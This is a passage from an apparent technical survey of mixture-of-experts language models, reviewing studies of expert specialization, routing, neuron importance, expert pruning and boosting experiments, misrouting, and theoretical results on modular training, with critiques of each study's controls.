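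The argument covers only the disadvantage of grouping related features in one expert. Those features may also need some of the same computation, which a single expert would have to learn only once. Dai and colleagues designed shared experts to avoid learning the same knowledge several times. Whether the benefit outweighs the disadvantage is an empirical question, and the answer could vary from layer to layer.

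The second argument is that load balancing within small batches spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts, so each expert receives tokens from many subjects. This argument is weaker for models balanced over large batches, and even with small batches, the tokens an expert receives may be related. If the router sent all numbers to one expert and all verbs to another, each expert would have a consistent role across subjects.

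For evidence, Lasy and colleagues looked for the features of the hidden state that most affect whether an expert runs. They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state into features, then calculated each expert's routing margin:

margin of expert i = gᵢ − τᵢ

An expert's margin is gᵢ − τᵢ, where gᵢ is its logit and τᵢ is the k-th highest logit among the other experts. The expert runs if its margin is positive. With k = 2 and logits of 2, 1, −1 and 0, the first expert has a margin of 2 and the fourth a margin of −1. The researchers estimated how far the margin would fall without a given feature, and favoured features that supported the expert mainly on tokens where it ran. They assigned each feature only to the expert for which it scored highest. This keeps common features from appearing on every list, but an expert's list may lack some features that strongly affect its routing.

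Each expert's top 20 features fell into about 11 clusters of meaning, compared with 16.6 for random assignment. The random figure assumes that the roughly 50 clusters are the same size. If five of them contained half of all features, 20 random features would cover only about 13.4 clusters, and the observed figure would be closer to chance. Shuffling the features among experts would give a better baseline. Lasy and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that experts retain some thematic coherence. The counts come from one late layer in each model, layer 15 in OLMoE and layer 20 in gpt-oss-20b.

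One randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, has a mixture of features that no ordinary subject covers. They include features for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), program code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components ("diode", "resistor").

Features of this kind predict routing well. In the same layer of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier using them to predict which experts would run had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 using the current token and 0.36 using the current and previous tokens. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the F1 was 0.74 with features and 0.56 with the current token alone. The current token therefore predicts routing much better in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b. When the gpt-oss-20b classifier could use only one feature per token, its F1 fell to 0.19. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that experts have several meanings,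 but recognizing a single broad domain could also require many features.

### Why the same kind of label scored 0.8 and 0.3

Lasy and colleagues compared their feature-based descriptions of experts with labels produced by Herbst and colleagues' method, again using a language model as the judge.

| Basis of the prediction | F1 in gpt-oss-20b | F1 in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
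| Passages with the strongest outputs (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features of the hidden state | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In OLMoE, labels based on the strongest outputs did worse than a simple list of tokens, and for 19 percent of experts the labels scored zero because they were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.8, but the tests differ in several ways, so the results may not conflict.

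Much of the gap comes from the mix of passages. Herbst and colleagues used ten passages from the expert and ten from others, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85, so the same answer gives 0.26. A label that accepts 80 percent of an expert's passages and 20 percent of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 on the first mix and 0.55 on the second.

The remaining drop is more informative. Lasy and colleagues tested labels on passages ordinarily routed to the expert, not only on those that produced its strongest outputs, and told the judge to reject vague matches. A label can therefore fit the passages that produce an expert's strongest outputs but not most of the passages it processes.

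Their own descriptions have the advantage of being longer. They draw on 45 features per expert and can list many separate patterns, whereas the labels of Herbst and colleagues are limited to 12 words. A longer description can fit more passages even if the expert has a single role that is hard to state briefly. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description but raised its score by only about 0.03.

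Length is only part of the explanation. When a language model instead described whole passages that had reached the expert in gpt-oss-20b, without separating them by feature, its descriptions were broad, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of only 0.30. Separating the passages by feature raised precision to 0.47, while recall fell to 0.64. About half of these descriptions' predictions that an expert will run are therefore still wrong. Two people who judged 150 of the examples agreed with the language model about as often as with each other, so careless judging probably does not explain the errors.

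### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues do not try to describe experts in words. They score each neuron by how much it adds to the layer's output over all the text from one domain:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) × ‖w‖

A neuron's importance is ‖w‖ · √(Σ(pa)²), where the sum runs over the tokens the expert processes, p is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector the neuron writes to the output. Suppose an expert processes two tokens with a router weight of 0.5 each, and one of its neurons has activations of 6 and 8. The products pa are 3 and 4, and the square root of 9 + 16 is 5. If ‖w‖ is 2, the neuron's importance is 10.

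The study's nine groups of text are free-form and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus code. The top 6.25 percent of neurons for different groups overlapped by 15 to 24 percent, compared with 58 to 74 percent for two samples of the same group. Equally large sets of neurons chosen at random would overlap by 6.25 percent.

Two samples of one group share a format and a mix of datasets as well as a subject. Comparing the free-form and multiple-choice versions of medicine is a stricter test of the effect of subject. In five of the six models, the neurons that mattered for the two versions overlapped by 41 to 52 percent, well above the average for different groups but below the figures for samples of the same group. Subject therefore affects which neurons matter, and so do format and source. A clear gap between groups also remained when Zhou and colleagues compared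 only free-form texts with each other, or only multiple-choice ones.

The differences could arise because the router sends each domain to different experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the most that two domains' lists could overlap, given the number of neurons each domain draws from each expert. They assumed that an expert's neurons ranked in the same order for every domain, so that two domains drawing 50 neurons from the same expert would draw the same 50. On this assumption, the average overlap between groups would be 28.9 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 39.9 percent in OLMoE. The observed overlaps were 16.3 and 23.7 percent. Some of the shortfall is sampling noise, since even two samples of one domain produce different lists, but the shortfall suggests that one expert uses partly different neurons for medicine and for code.

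This supports the idea that an expert contains several functions, but it does not show that those functions are unrelated. For example, an expert might close brackets in both LaTeX and Python but use different neurons for each. The neurons are also seldom tied to one domain. Only 10 to 24 percent were at least twice as important in their main group of text as in any other, and 75 to 85 percent of those had the same main group in new text.

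Zhou and colleagues call an expert enriched for a domain if that domain's share of the exclusive neurons is larger in the expert than in the layer as a whole. For example, if medicine accounts for 10 percent of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30 percent of those in one expert, the expert is enriched threefold for medicine. The router sends a domain's text more often to experts enriched for that domain, so routing can depend on domain even when no expert is dedicated to one. An expert enriched for medicine still contains neurons for other domains and processes their text.

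The ranking identifies neurons that the models depend on. The researchers tested this by setting the top 10 percent for one domain to zero. Without the code neurons, accuracy on two programming tests fell to 0.4 percent or less in all six models, from as high as 98 percent. Removing a random 10 percent lowered no score by more than 16 points.

It is less clear that the model depends on the top code neurons only for code. The top 10 percent includes neurons that also rank high in other domains, and Zhou and colleagues ran only the tests that matched the removed domain. To show a double dissociation, they would also need mathematics scores after removing the code neurons and programming scores after removing the mathematics neurons. The damage also depended on task format. Removing Qwen3.5's top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice text lowered its score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from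 84 to 37 percent, while removing those for free-form Chinese text lowered it only to 77 percent.

### The same tokens in different domains

Different domains contain different words, so vocabulary could account for the different neurons. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recalculating each neuron's importance from only the token types that occur in both halves of all nine groups.

| Model | Overlap between domains, all tokens → shared tokens | Overlap within a domain, all tokens → shared tokens | Gap retained | Shared token types |
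|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.3% → 28.8% | 66.1% → 71.7% | 86% | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5% → 30.5% | 66.2% → 72.7% | 90% | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 19.3% → 30.1% | 66.4% → 72.8% | 91% | 11 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.7% → 33.0% | 69.7% → 75.0% | 83% | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 15.2% → 36.3% | 57.8% → 73.6% | 88% | 10 |
| OLMoE | 23.68% → 48.24% | 74.33% → 85.66% | 74% | 8 |

In OLMoE, the overlap between domains doubled when the comparison was limited to tokens of the same type, so vocabulary explains a good part of the original difference. This fits the strong link between token and route that Lasy and colleagues found in the same model. But overlap within a domain was still 37 points higher than overlap between domains, down from 51 points for all tokens. Even more of the gap remained in the other models.

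The test covers only 6 to 11 token types, which make up 9 to 16 percent of the text. A type that occurs in both Chinese prose and program code is probably a punctuation mark, a digit or a line break. The result may not hold for nouns and verbs, which convey more of a text's subject.

Keeping the token types the same also doesn't control for how often each type occurs. If most shared tokens in code are line breaks and most in medical prose are commas, the lists of important neurons will differ even if each token uses the same neurons everywhere. A fairer test would compare commas only with commas, and so on for each token type, then average the results. Olson and colleagues avoided this problem in their routing test by comparing two occurrences of the same word. Until someone does the same for neurons, the gap in the table is an upper estimate of what context contributes for these tokens.

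### Changes during training

An expert's function can change after its routing has settled. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons and whole experts by importance at successive checkpoints of OLMoE. From one checkpoint to the next, the median correlation was 0.94 for the neuron rankings and 0.99 for the expert rankings. The small changes accumulated, and the correlation between the neuron rankings at 20 billion and 5 trillion training tokens was only 0.34.

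They also picked out 240 cases, each for one domain and layer, in which neurons changed rank substantially while no more than 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts. On new text, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again. The experts' contents can evidently change while their shares of the load stay almost the same. However, the kinds of tokens each expert receives could also have changed, because two experts can exchange tokens of different kinds without changing how many each receives. The domain lists already differed clearly after 20 billion tokens, so training seems to have rearranged neurons within an early division by domain. Later training on instructions and preferences changed the rankings much less.

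*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) uses features from sparse autoencoders to measure how far experts specialize by meaning. Its Semantic Specialization Index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal degree of specialization. A rise and fall during training does not establish such an optimum, because other things that change over time could affect both specialization and performance. But it is evidence against treating more specialization as a sign of a better model, as are the upcycled models that outperformed a more specialized one trained from scratch.

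### One task or several

The three accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different parts of the computation. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert's strongest outputs, Lasy and colleagues describe the conditions under which the router selects it, and Zhou and colleagues describe each neuron's total contribution. All three find that broad domains are too coarse to describe an expert and that lists of tokens leave out too much. Herbst and colleagues also say that some superposition probably remains and that it could occur between experts too.

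A one-sentence label can still omit most of what an expert does. Suppose an expert closes brackets on 5 percent of its tokens, with output vectors of length 10, and continues recipes on the other 95 percent, with vectors of length 2. The passages with its strongest outputs would all contain brackets, so the label "closes brackets" would score perfectly on them, and the expert would pass a trigger-and-target test based on that label. The recipes would show up in the features that predict its routing and in the importance scores of Zhou and colleagues, which add up squared contributions. For every 100 tokens, brackets would contribute 5 × 100 = 500 and recipes 95 × 4 = 380.

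An expert that seems to handle unrelated topics can also be performing a single task. Many triggers of the gpt-oss-20b expert whose list includes injuries and diodes are pieces of longer words, such as "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", and another of its features covers the ends of brand names. Perhaps the expert helps complete rare words, which occur in text about injuries and electronics, among other subjects. Its response to program code and scientific notation fits this explanation less well. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs with similar content or inputs that need similar processing. Their cluster counts cannot settle this because the clustering compares only descriptions of the inputs.

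Comparing the expert's outputs on medical and electronic text would help show whether it completes words or has separate functions. If it completes words, it should promote the missing part of the word in both kinds of text, probably with many of the same neurons. If it has separate functions, the two kinds of text should use different neurons and produce unrelated effects. Zhou and colleagues found that different groups of text use different neurons within the same experts, which makes separate functions more likely in general, but their nine groups are much broader than the features in dispute.

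A more direct test would switch off only the neurons that an expert uses for one of its supposed functions. If switching off one set of neurons made the expert fail on medical terms but not electronic ones, and switching off another set did the reverse, the two functions would be separable within the expert. If it failed on both kinds of terms each time, a single label would describe it more accurately.

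## What happens when experts are removed, masked or boosted

Counts, labels and neuron scores show what an expert does, but not whether the model needs that expert to do it. To test this, researchers remove experts, mask them so that the router cannot select them, or raise their weights, and then measure how the model's performance changes.

### A test for separate functions

An expert has a separate function if removing it harms one ability much more than others, and more than removing another expert that processes as many tokens would. Testing the first condition calls for a double dissociation, which requires at least two groups of experts and two abilities. In the invented example below, a researcher removes one group at a time and measures the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The third group is not specialized in either subject, but it processes as much mathematics as the first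 group and as much code as the second.

| Experts removed | Loss in mathematics | Loss in code |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer mathematics | 20 | 4 |
| Prefer code | 5 | 18 |
| No preference, equally busy | 6 | 6 |

The first two rows form a two-by-two comparison. Adding the losses in each group's own domain and subtracting the other two gives (20 + 18) − (4 + 5) = 29 points of selective harm. Testing only one group can mislead, because one test may be more fragile than the other whichever group is removed. For example, if removing the mathematics experts lowered the mathematics score by 25 points and the code score by 15, the harm would look selective. But if removing the code experts lowered the same scores by 15 and 5, the selective harm would be (25 + 5) − (15 + 15) = 0.

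The third row controls for how many tokens the removed experts process. The router sends more mathematical tokens to mathematics experts than to code experts, so removing the mathematics experts affects more of those tokens. This can hurt performance, for instance by changing the size of the layer's output, even if the removed experts contain nothing specific to mathematics.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of crossed comparison for neurons. Experiments on whole experts usually include only part of this design.

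### Removing the experts that one domain prefers

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) came closest to the full test in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They worked with DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. For each of mathematics, science and code, they listed the 128 experts in each layer that received the most router weight on sample problems. They then removed the experts that appeared on only one domain's list and tested the model on all three domains.

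| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 (−9.8) | 69.2 (−1.7) | 65.3 (+2.0) |
| Science only | 79.3 (+2.3) | 59.1 (−11.8) | 61.1 (−2.3) |
| Code only | 78.7 (+1.6) | 71.7 (+0.8) | 55.7 (−7.6) |

Each removal lowered performance mainly in the domain it targeted. For mathematics and code, the formula above gives about 21 points of selective harm. This is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1's experts differ in ways that matter for these tasks.

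The result is weaker evidence that the experts hold separate abilities. The model kept 87 percent of its AIME score after losing every expert found only on the mathematics list, so most of what it needs for those problems lies in experts that other domains also use. Dong and colleagues did not remove a group of general experts with the same traffic for comparison, and they do not give the size of each group. The tests are also small. AIME has 30 problems, so a loss of 9.8 points is about three problems. Dong and colleagues also chose the science experts using GPQA-main, which includes the questions in the science test.

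The result also depends on how one ranks the experts. In a second version, Dong and colleagues multiplied the router's weight by the length of the expert's output and gave extra weight to tokens that the layer changes a lot. Removing the code group then lowered the code score by only 1.1 points, and removing the mathematics group lowered the mathematics score by 4.4, while removing the science group still lowered the science score by 12.7. They suspect that the lists overlap more under this ranking, which leaves fewer experts to remove.

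### Keeping only the experts for one domain

Engineers who want a smaller model for a single purpose do the reverse and keep only the experts that matter for that purpose. Dong and colleagues used their second score to choose which half of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep for one domain, then tested the pruned models on that domain and others. The last row shows the results of keeping a random half.

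| Half kept for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Medical exam | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| Code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |
| Random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 57.7 | 7.6 |

The model lost almost no performance in the domain for which the retained half of its experts was chosen, but it often lost a lot in other domains. The losses were smaller in related domains, such as medicine when the retained half was chosen for science. The half kept for mathematics did much better on code than a random half, so the two domains must share many important experts. It did worse than a random half on the medical exam, which suggests that it leaves out experts that are important for medicine.

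"Mathematics" only loosely describes what the retained experts have in common. When Dong and colleagues selected experts using mathematical text like that used in pretraining, the pruned model scored only 29.3 on AIME, compared with 79.2 when they used sample problems together with DeepSeek-R1's own solutions. The experts that matter for AIME seem to be the ones the model uses to write out a solution, which may not be the ones it uses to read about mathematics.

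The same experiments show that routing counts can be a poor predictor of an expert's importance. Keeping the half of the experts that ran most often gave an AIME score of 19.3, while keeping the half with the most router weight gave 70.1. The two selections shared about 90 percent of their experts, so roughly 13 of the 128 retained experts in each layer accounted for the gap. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture but does not write out long reasoning, was far less sensitive, scoring 55.7 on AIME both before and after pruning by frequency.

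*Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports uneven losses from removing half the experts of a Phi model for one domain at a time, with the largest drops after pruning for law and psychology.

If abilities followed expert boundaries, removing whole experts should work better than removing neurons from many experts. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches across 11 tasks, with mixed results. In GLM-4.7-Flash, keeping three quarters of the neurons gave an average score of 71.9, compared with 69.0 for keeping three quarters of the experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping half the experts gave 60.8, compared with 52.7 for keeping half the neurons, using the better of two ways to choose them.

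### Experts that everything depends on

An expert can be essential to a model without being a specialist. Wang and colleagues tested this on the standing committees of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the few experts in each layer that rank high in nearly every MMLU domain. They masked one layer's committee at a time, shared its routing weight among the remaining experts, and scored the model's answers.

| Layer masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
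|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Masking a few experts in a single layer did severe damage, probably by disrupting the way the model produces an answer rather than by removing knowledge. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. Of the answers it gave, between 5 and 19 percent were correct, while guessing would give 25 percent. Wang and colleagues identified the committees from routing at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, which would fit this explanation.

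They acknowledge that they did not systematically mask random experts, or experts used just as often, for comparison. Without that control, it's possible that removing whichever experts were most heavily weighted at that position would cause the same damage. The scores also cover MMLU as a whole, so they can't show whether some abilities suffered more than others.

A few experts seem vital to almost any output. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three from the last layer raised it only to 8.71. The two groups come from opposite ends of the model, so depth may explain part of the difference. Without such experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and could no longer reason, so a test limited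 to mathematics would make these experts look specialized in mathematics.

*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) simulated language disorders by disabling experts one at a time. Disabling any one of 551 experts lowered scores on tests of meaning, and disabling any one of 1,020 lowered scores on a test of grammar, in most cases only slightly. Some of the experts that did the most damage when disabled were the same for both. The researchers left these out of later experiments to keep each simulated disorder specific, so their choice of experts accounts for part of the separation between disorders.

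Experts might still have functions much narrower than a domain. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for experts tied to a single question, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. The researchers switched off the experts found for a question and, for comparison, random experts or experts found for a different question. Switching off a different question's experts was only 2 to 3 percent more disruptive than switching off random ones, so the method seldom picks experts that the model needs for all questions. Switching off the question's own experts was far more disruptive. In GLM-4.5-Air, it removed the correct answer in every language for 69 of 381 questions.

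This control is better than most because it rules out the explanation that the experts are important in general. But the result could still reflect how often the experts are used, since experts identified for one question may rarely be activated on another.

### Boosting an expert

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, strengthened experts instead of removing them. They estimated how strongly each token in a subject's questions affects the model's loss, and called the most influential tokens domain-specific and the rest common. They then scored every expert:

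g = P(expert runs | domain) × [P(domain-specific token | expert) − P(common token | expert)]

For example, an expert that runs on 20 percent of the tokens, 60 percent of which are domain-specific, scores 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. The formula doesn't compare the domain with others, so an expert that handled the influential tokens in every subject would count as a specialist in all of them.

In each of ten models, Do and colleagues tripled the router weight of the top-scoring expert for mathematics. They tested the models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Scores rose in every model, by 3 to 45 percent, and the researchers conclude that each model has at least one mathematics expert.

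That conclusion needs a comparison with boosting a random expert, or one used equally often, and they report neither. They also don't test whether boosting a mathematics expert helps or harms other subjects. Their "non-target" tests cover mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry again, using questions from other benchmarks. Some of the gains there are large but come from few questions. The most striking is gpt-oss-20b's improvement on GPQA biology from 47.4 to 84.2 percent, which is seven more correct answers out of 19.

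Their own follow-up experiments weaken the case further. Without boosting, gpt-oss-20b answered 76.4 percent of MMLU-Pro's biology questions correctly. Boosting the top 5 or top 10 biology experts lowered the score to about 73, while boosting the top 20 raised it to 78.7. Multiplying the weights of those 20 experts by 0.1 or by 10 gave the same score, 77.0. If these experts held the model's knowledge of biology, weakening them tenfold should have lowered the score. MMLU-Pro has 717 biology questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and several of these differences could be due to chance.

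It is also unclear whether the factor always boosts the expert. Do and colleagues describe it as multiplying the expert's router weight or its logit. Tripling a positive logit makes the expert more likely to run, but tripling a logit of −1 gives −3, which makes it less likely.

Ternovtsii and Bilak used random experts as controls in their small geometric-routing model, in which each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction to the output. Blocking an expert associated with time words made those words 34 percent less probable, and blocking one associated with places made place words 23 percent less probable. Blocking a random expert had no measurable effect. However, each layer makes only 12 selections per token from 1,024 experts, so a random expert would run on about 1 percent of tokens, and blocking it would usually change nothing. Blocking the experts for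 numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because they rarely ran on the test prompts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak got a more selective result by rewriting an expert's output direction. Doing this to the place expert lowered the probability of place words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts. Steering a token's routing position toward the time expert had a larger effect, raising the probability of time words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts. But steering changes the scores of all the experts in the layer, so other experts may have caused part of the increase.

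These experiments show that a single expert can have a specific, predictable effect on the output. Such an effect is much easier to produce in this design than in a large language model, because each expert has only one output direction, which limits what it can do. Even so, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15 percent of their experts to be clear specialists.

### When one expert is nearly enough

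An expert may also matter little because the other experts selected for the same token are enough. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) studied this in DeepSeekMoE, which runs six routed experts and two shared ones on each token. It compared the hidden state after adding only the top-weighted expert's output with the hidden state after adding all six outputs. Their cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers. Perplexity rose by only 5 percent when the model ran one routed expert per token instead of six.

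The cosine similarity is a poor measure of how similar the experts' outputs are, because both hidden states include the same residual stream. For example, if the residual stream is (10, 0, 0) and two experts output (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the outputs are orthogonal, but adding each to the residual stream gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99.

The small rise in perplexity suggests that the lower-ranked experts add little on most tokens. It doesn't show that the model could do without any particular expert, because every expert remained available to the tokens that ranked it first. Chaudhari and colleagues also measured an average over all tokens, which can hide much worse predictions on the few difficult ones.

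### Better routes that the router does not choose

Most of these experiments use the router's choices to decide which experts to test. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested the choices themselves. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve hard mathematics problems and kept only solutions with the right answer. At each token, they replaced the eight experts selected in the last layer with each of 32 alternative sets of eight. They drew these sets at random from the 32 experts that the router scored highest, with higher-scored experts more likely to be drawn. Every route required the same amount of computation. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the solution's next token under each route.

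| Average probability under the alternatives | Fraction of tokens | Router's choice was best of 33 | Probability, router's choice | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Almost any of these routes would work for easy tokens, but on the hardest tokens the best alternative raised the probability of the next token by about 20 percentage points. The increase was between 12 and 25 points in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

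Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. Suppose that experts 1 and 2 would give a loss of 1.2 on a token and experts 1 and 3 would give 0.7. If the router selects 1 and 2, training never computes the 0.7. In a layer that rescales the selected weights to sum to one, the gradient of the loss C for expert j's logit is

wⱼ ∇C · (FFNⱼ(h) − y)

if expert j ran, and zero if it did not. Here wⱼ is the expert's weight, y is the layer's combined output and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. In layers that do not rescale the weights, the logit of an idle expert does receive a gradient, but the gradient does not depend on what that expert would have computed. The balancing loss does not help, because it uses only the experts' loads and probabilities. It can lead the router to try neglected experts more often, but it carries no information about which of them would have been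 better for a given token.

The gap of 20 points probably overstates how badly the router chooses, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of 33 routes knowing which token came next. For example, a solution might continue equally well with "so" or "thus" and happen to continue with "thus". Some alternative route will favour "thus" and look better in hindsight, although it is no better at mathematics. They acknowledge that some tokens may have been lucky choices of this kind. The ranks also suggest that the router's choice on hard tokens is mediocre rather than terrible. It was the best route less often than a random pick from the 33 would be (0.8 percent against 3), but among the best ten slightly more often (37 percent against 30).

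To test whether better routing would improve whole solutions, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer the lower-loss routes, using about 2,000 correct solutions. They then measured how often at least one of several attempts at a competition problem succeeded. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better for most numbers of attempts. Because every expert was frozen, the gain must come from using the experts differently. But the researchers compared the new router with the original, not with one trained on the same solutions in the ordinary way, so the extra training may explain some of the gain.

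Routing is therefore an unreliable sign of what an expert is good for. Most tokens are easy, and on these an expert's selection doesn't show that the model needed it, since other sets of experts would have predicted the next token about as well. On hard tokens, where the choice matters more, the selected experts are often not the ones that would have done best. An expert could be useful for mathematics and still receive few mathematical tokens, because the router settled on other experts early in training and never compared them with it. In the boosting experiments, raising an expert's weight may thus improve the answers because the router was underusing that expert, whether or not it specializes in the subject.

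The router may still be good at narrowing the experts down to a suitable group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the alternatives came from the quarter of the layer's experts that the router scored highest, so the study does not show that experts outside this group would do as well. The pruning results suggest that many would not, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1 on AIME when it kept the half of its experts with the most router weight, but 8.3 when it kept a random half.

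## Whether training finds or can be made to follow a chosen division

In a synthetic task, the researcher writes the rules that generate the data and knows which module should handle each rule, so they can check whether training finds that division.

### Tasks with known modules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks of this kind. In the simplest, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label for one of R rules. The correct answer is y = ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are constants specific to that rule. They made similar tasks for attention and recurrent networks, varied R from 2 to 32, and trained about 20,000 models of four types.

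| Model | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | Scores that the modules compute from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned function of the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | The rule label itself, with one module for each rule |

The three modular types have as many modules as there are rules. With enough capacity, the first three types can represent the perfect division built into GT-Modular, so if they do worse, the cause is their training.

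GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones only slightly. Modular-op came closer to the known division, but even a gate given only the rule label often failed to learn a one-to-one match.

Mittal and colleagues measured two kinds of failure, collapse (modules that go unused) and poor specialization. One of their scores for each is

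collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least used module)

poor specialization = 1 − I / log R

where I is the mutual information between module and rule, meaning how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Suppose that there are four rules, two modules handle one each, a third handles the other two, and the fourth is idle. Collapse is then 1. The module reveals 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the second score is 0.25. If all four modules contributed equally to every rule, collapse would be 0 and the second score 1. Both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased.

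Mittal and colleagues suggest adding a balancing loss, which these networks lacked, as a possible remedy. It should reduce collapse, though an even load does not guarantee specialization. The networks also blended the outputs of all their modules, the arrangement that Jacobs and colleagues criticized in 1991.

### A theorem about clustered data

Gradient descent can find the right division under favourable conditions, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, proved. Their data fall into K clusters. Each cluster has a center vector c and a label vector v, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. An example consists of several patches:

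- the label vector of its own cluster, with a plus or minus sign that is the correct answer;
- the center vector of its cluster;
- the label vector of a different cluster, with a random sign;
- random noise.

Theorem 4.1 covers any network that processes each patch separately and adds up the results. If the patch carrying the true label and the misleading patch vary in strength in the same way, such a network misclassifies at least one eighth of examples, however large it is.

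A simple case without noise or varying strengths shows why. Suppose the label patches are +v₁ and −v₂. The answer is plus if the center patch is c₁ and minus if it is c₂, so the network must score c₁ higher than c₂. If the patches are −v₁ and +v₂, the answers are reversed and the network must score c₂ higher. It cannot meet both requirements, so it fails in at least one of these four cases. The two signs disagree in half of all examples, so the network gets at least a quarter of that half, or an eighth of all examples, wrong.

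Theorem 4.2 states that an MoE layer can avoid this error. Its main conditions are:

- The router selects one expert per example, starts with all weights at zero, and has random noise added to its scores during training.
- The experts are small convolutional networks with a cubic activation function and small random initial weights.
- Every expert's update has the same length, so a busy expert does not learn faster than the others.
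- The number of training examples grows at least in proportion to the dimension d of the patches, and the number of experts is of order K log K log log d.

Training then reaches almost perfect accuracy with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The experts form K groups, each accurate on its own cluster, and the router sends nearly every example to the right group.

In the proof, noise at first spreads the examples almost evenly over the experts. Each expert's random initial weights happen to match one cluster's label vector best, and the cubic activation amplifies this small advantage. The router then learns which experts are good at which cluster. The experts therefore divide the examples along clusters already in the data, but which expert gets which cluster depends on chance. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a related proof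 in which the experts restart from new weights once the router has learned the clusters, which does not happen in ordinary language-model training.

Chance helps explain why the theorem needs more experts than clusters. If each expert drew one of four clusters at random, four experts would cover all the clusters only 9 percent of the time, and eight experts 62 percent. The lack of spare modules may have contributed to the collapse of Mittal and colleagues' networks. But Chen and colleagues also show a run in which four experts separated four clusters, so spare experts are not always necessary.

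Whether training separates the clusters also depends on whether the experts are linear or nonlinear. In a test with eight experts and four clusters, nonlinear experts reached 99.5 percent accuracy, and the mix of clusters within each expert had an entropy of 0.10. On this scale, 0 means each expert receives only one cluster and 1.39 means no separation. Linear experts reached 93.0 percent accuracy with an entropy of 1.30, although they could also have represented a perfect solution. In one run with perfect accuracy, four nonlinear experts received one cluster each and the other four received nothing.

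Text meets few of these conditions. A comma in a French legal document could be grouped with other punctuation, other French text or other legal text, and the theorem does not predict which grouping a router would follow.

### Task experts in a small transformer

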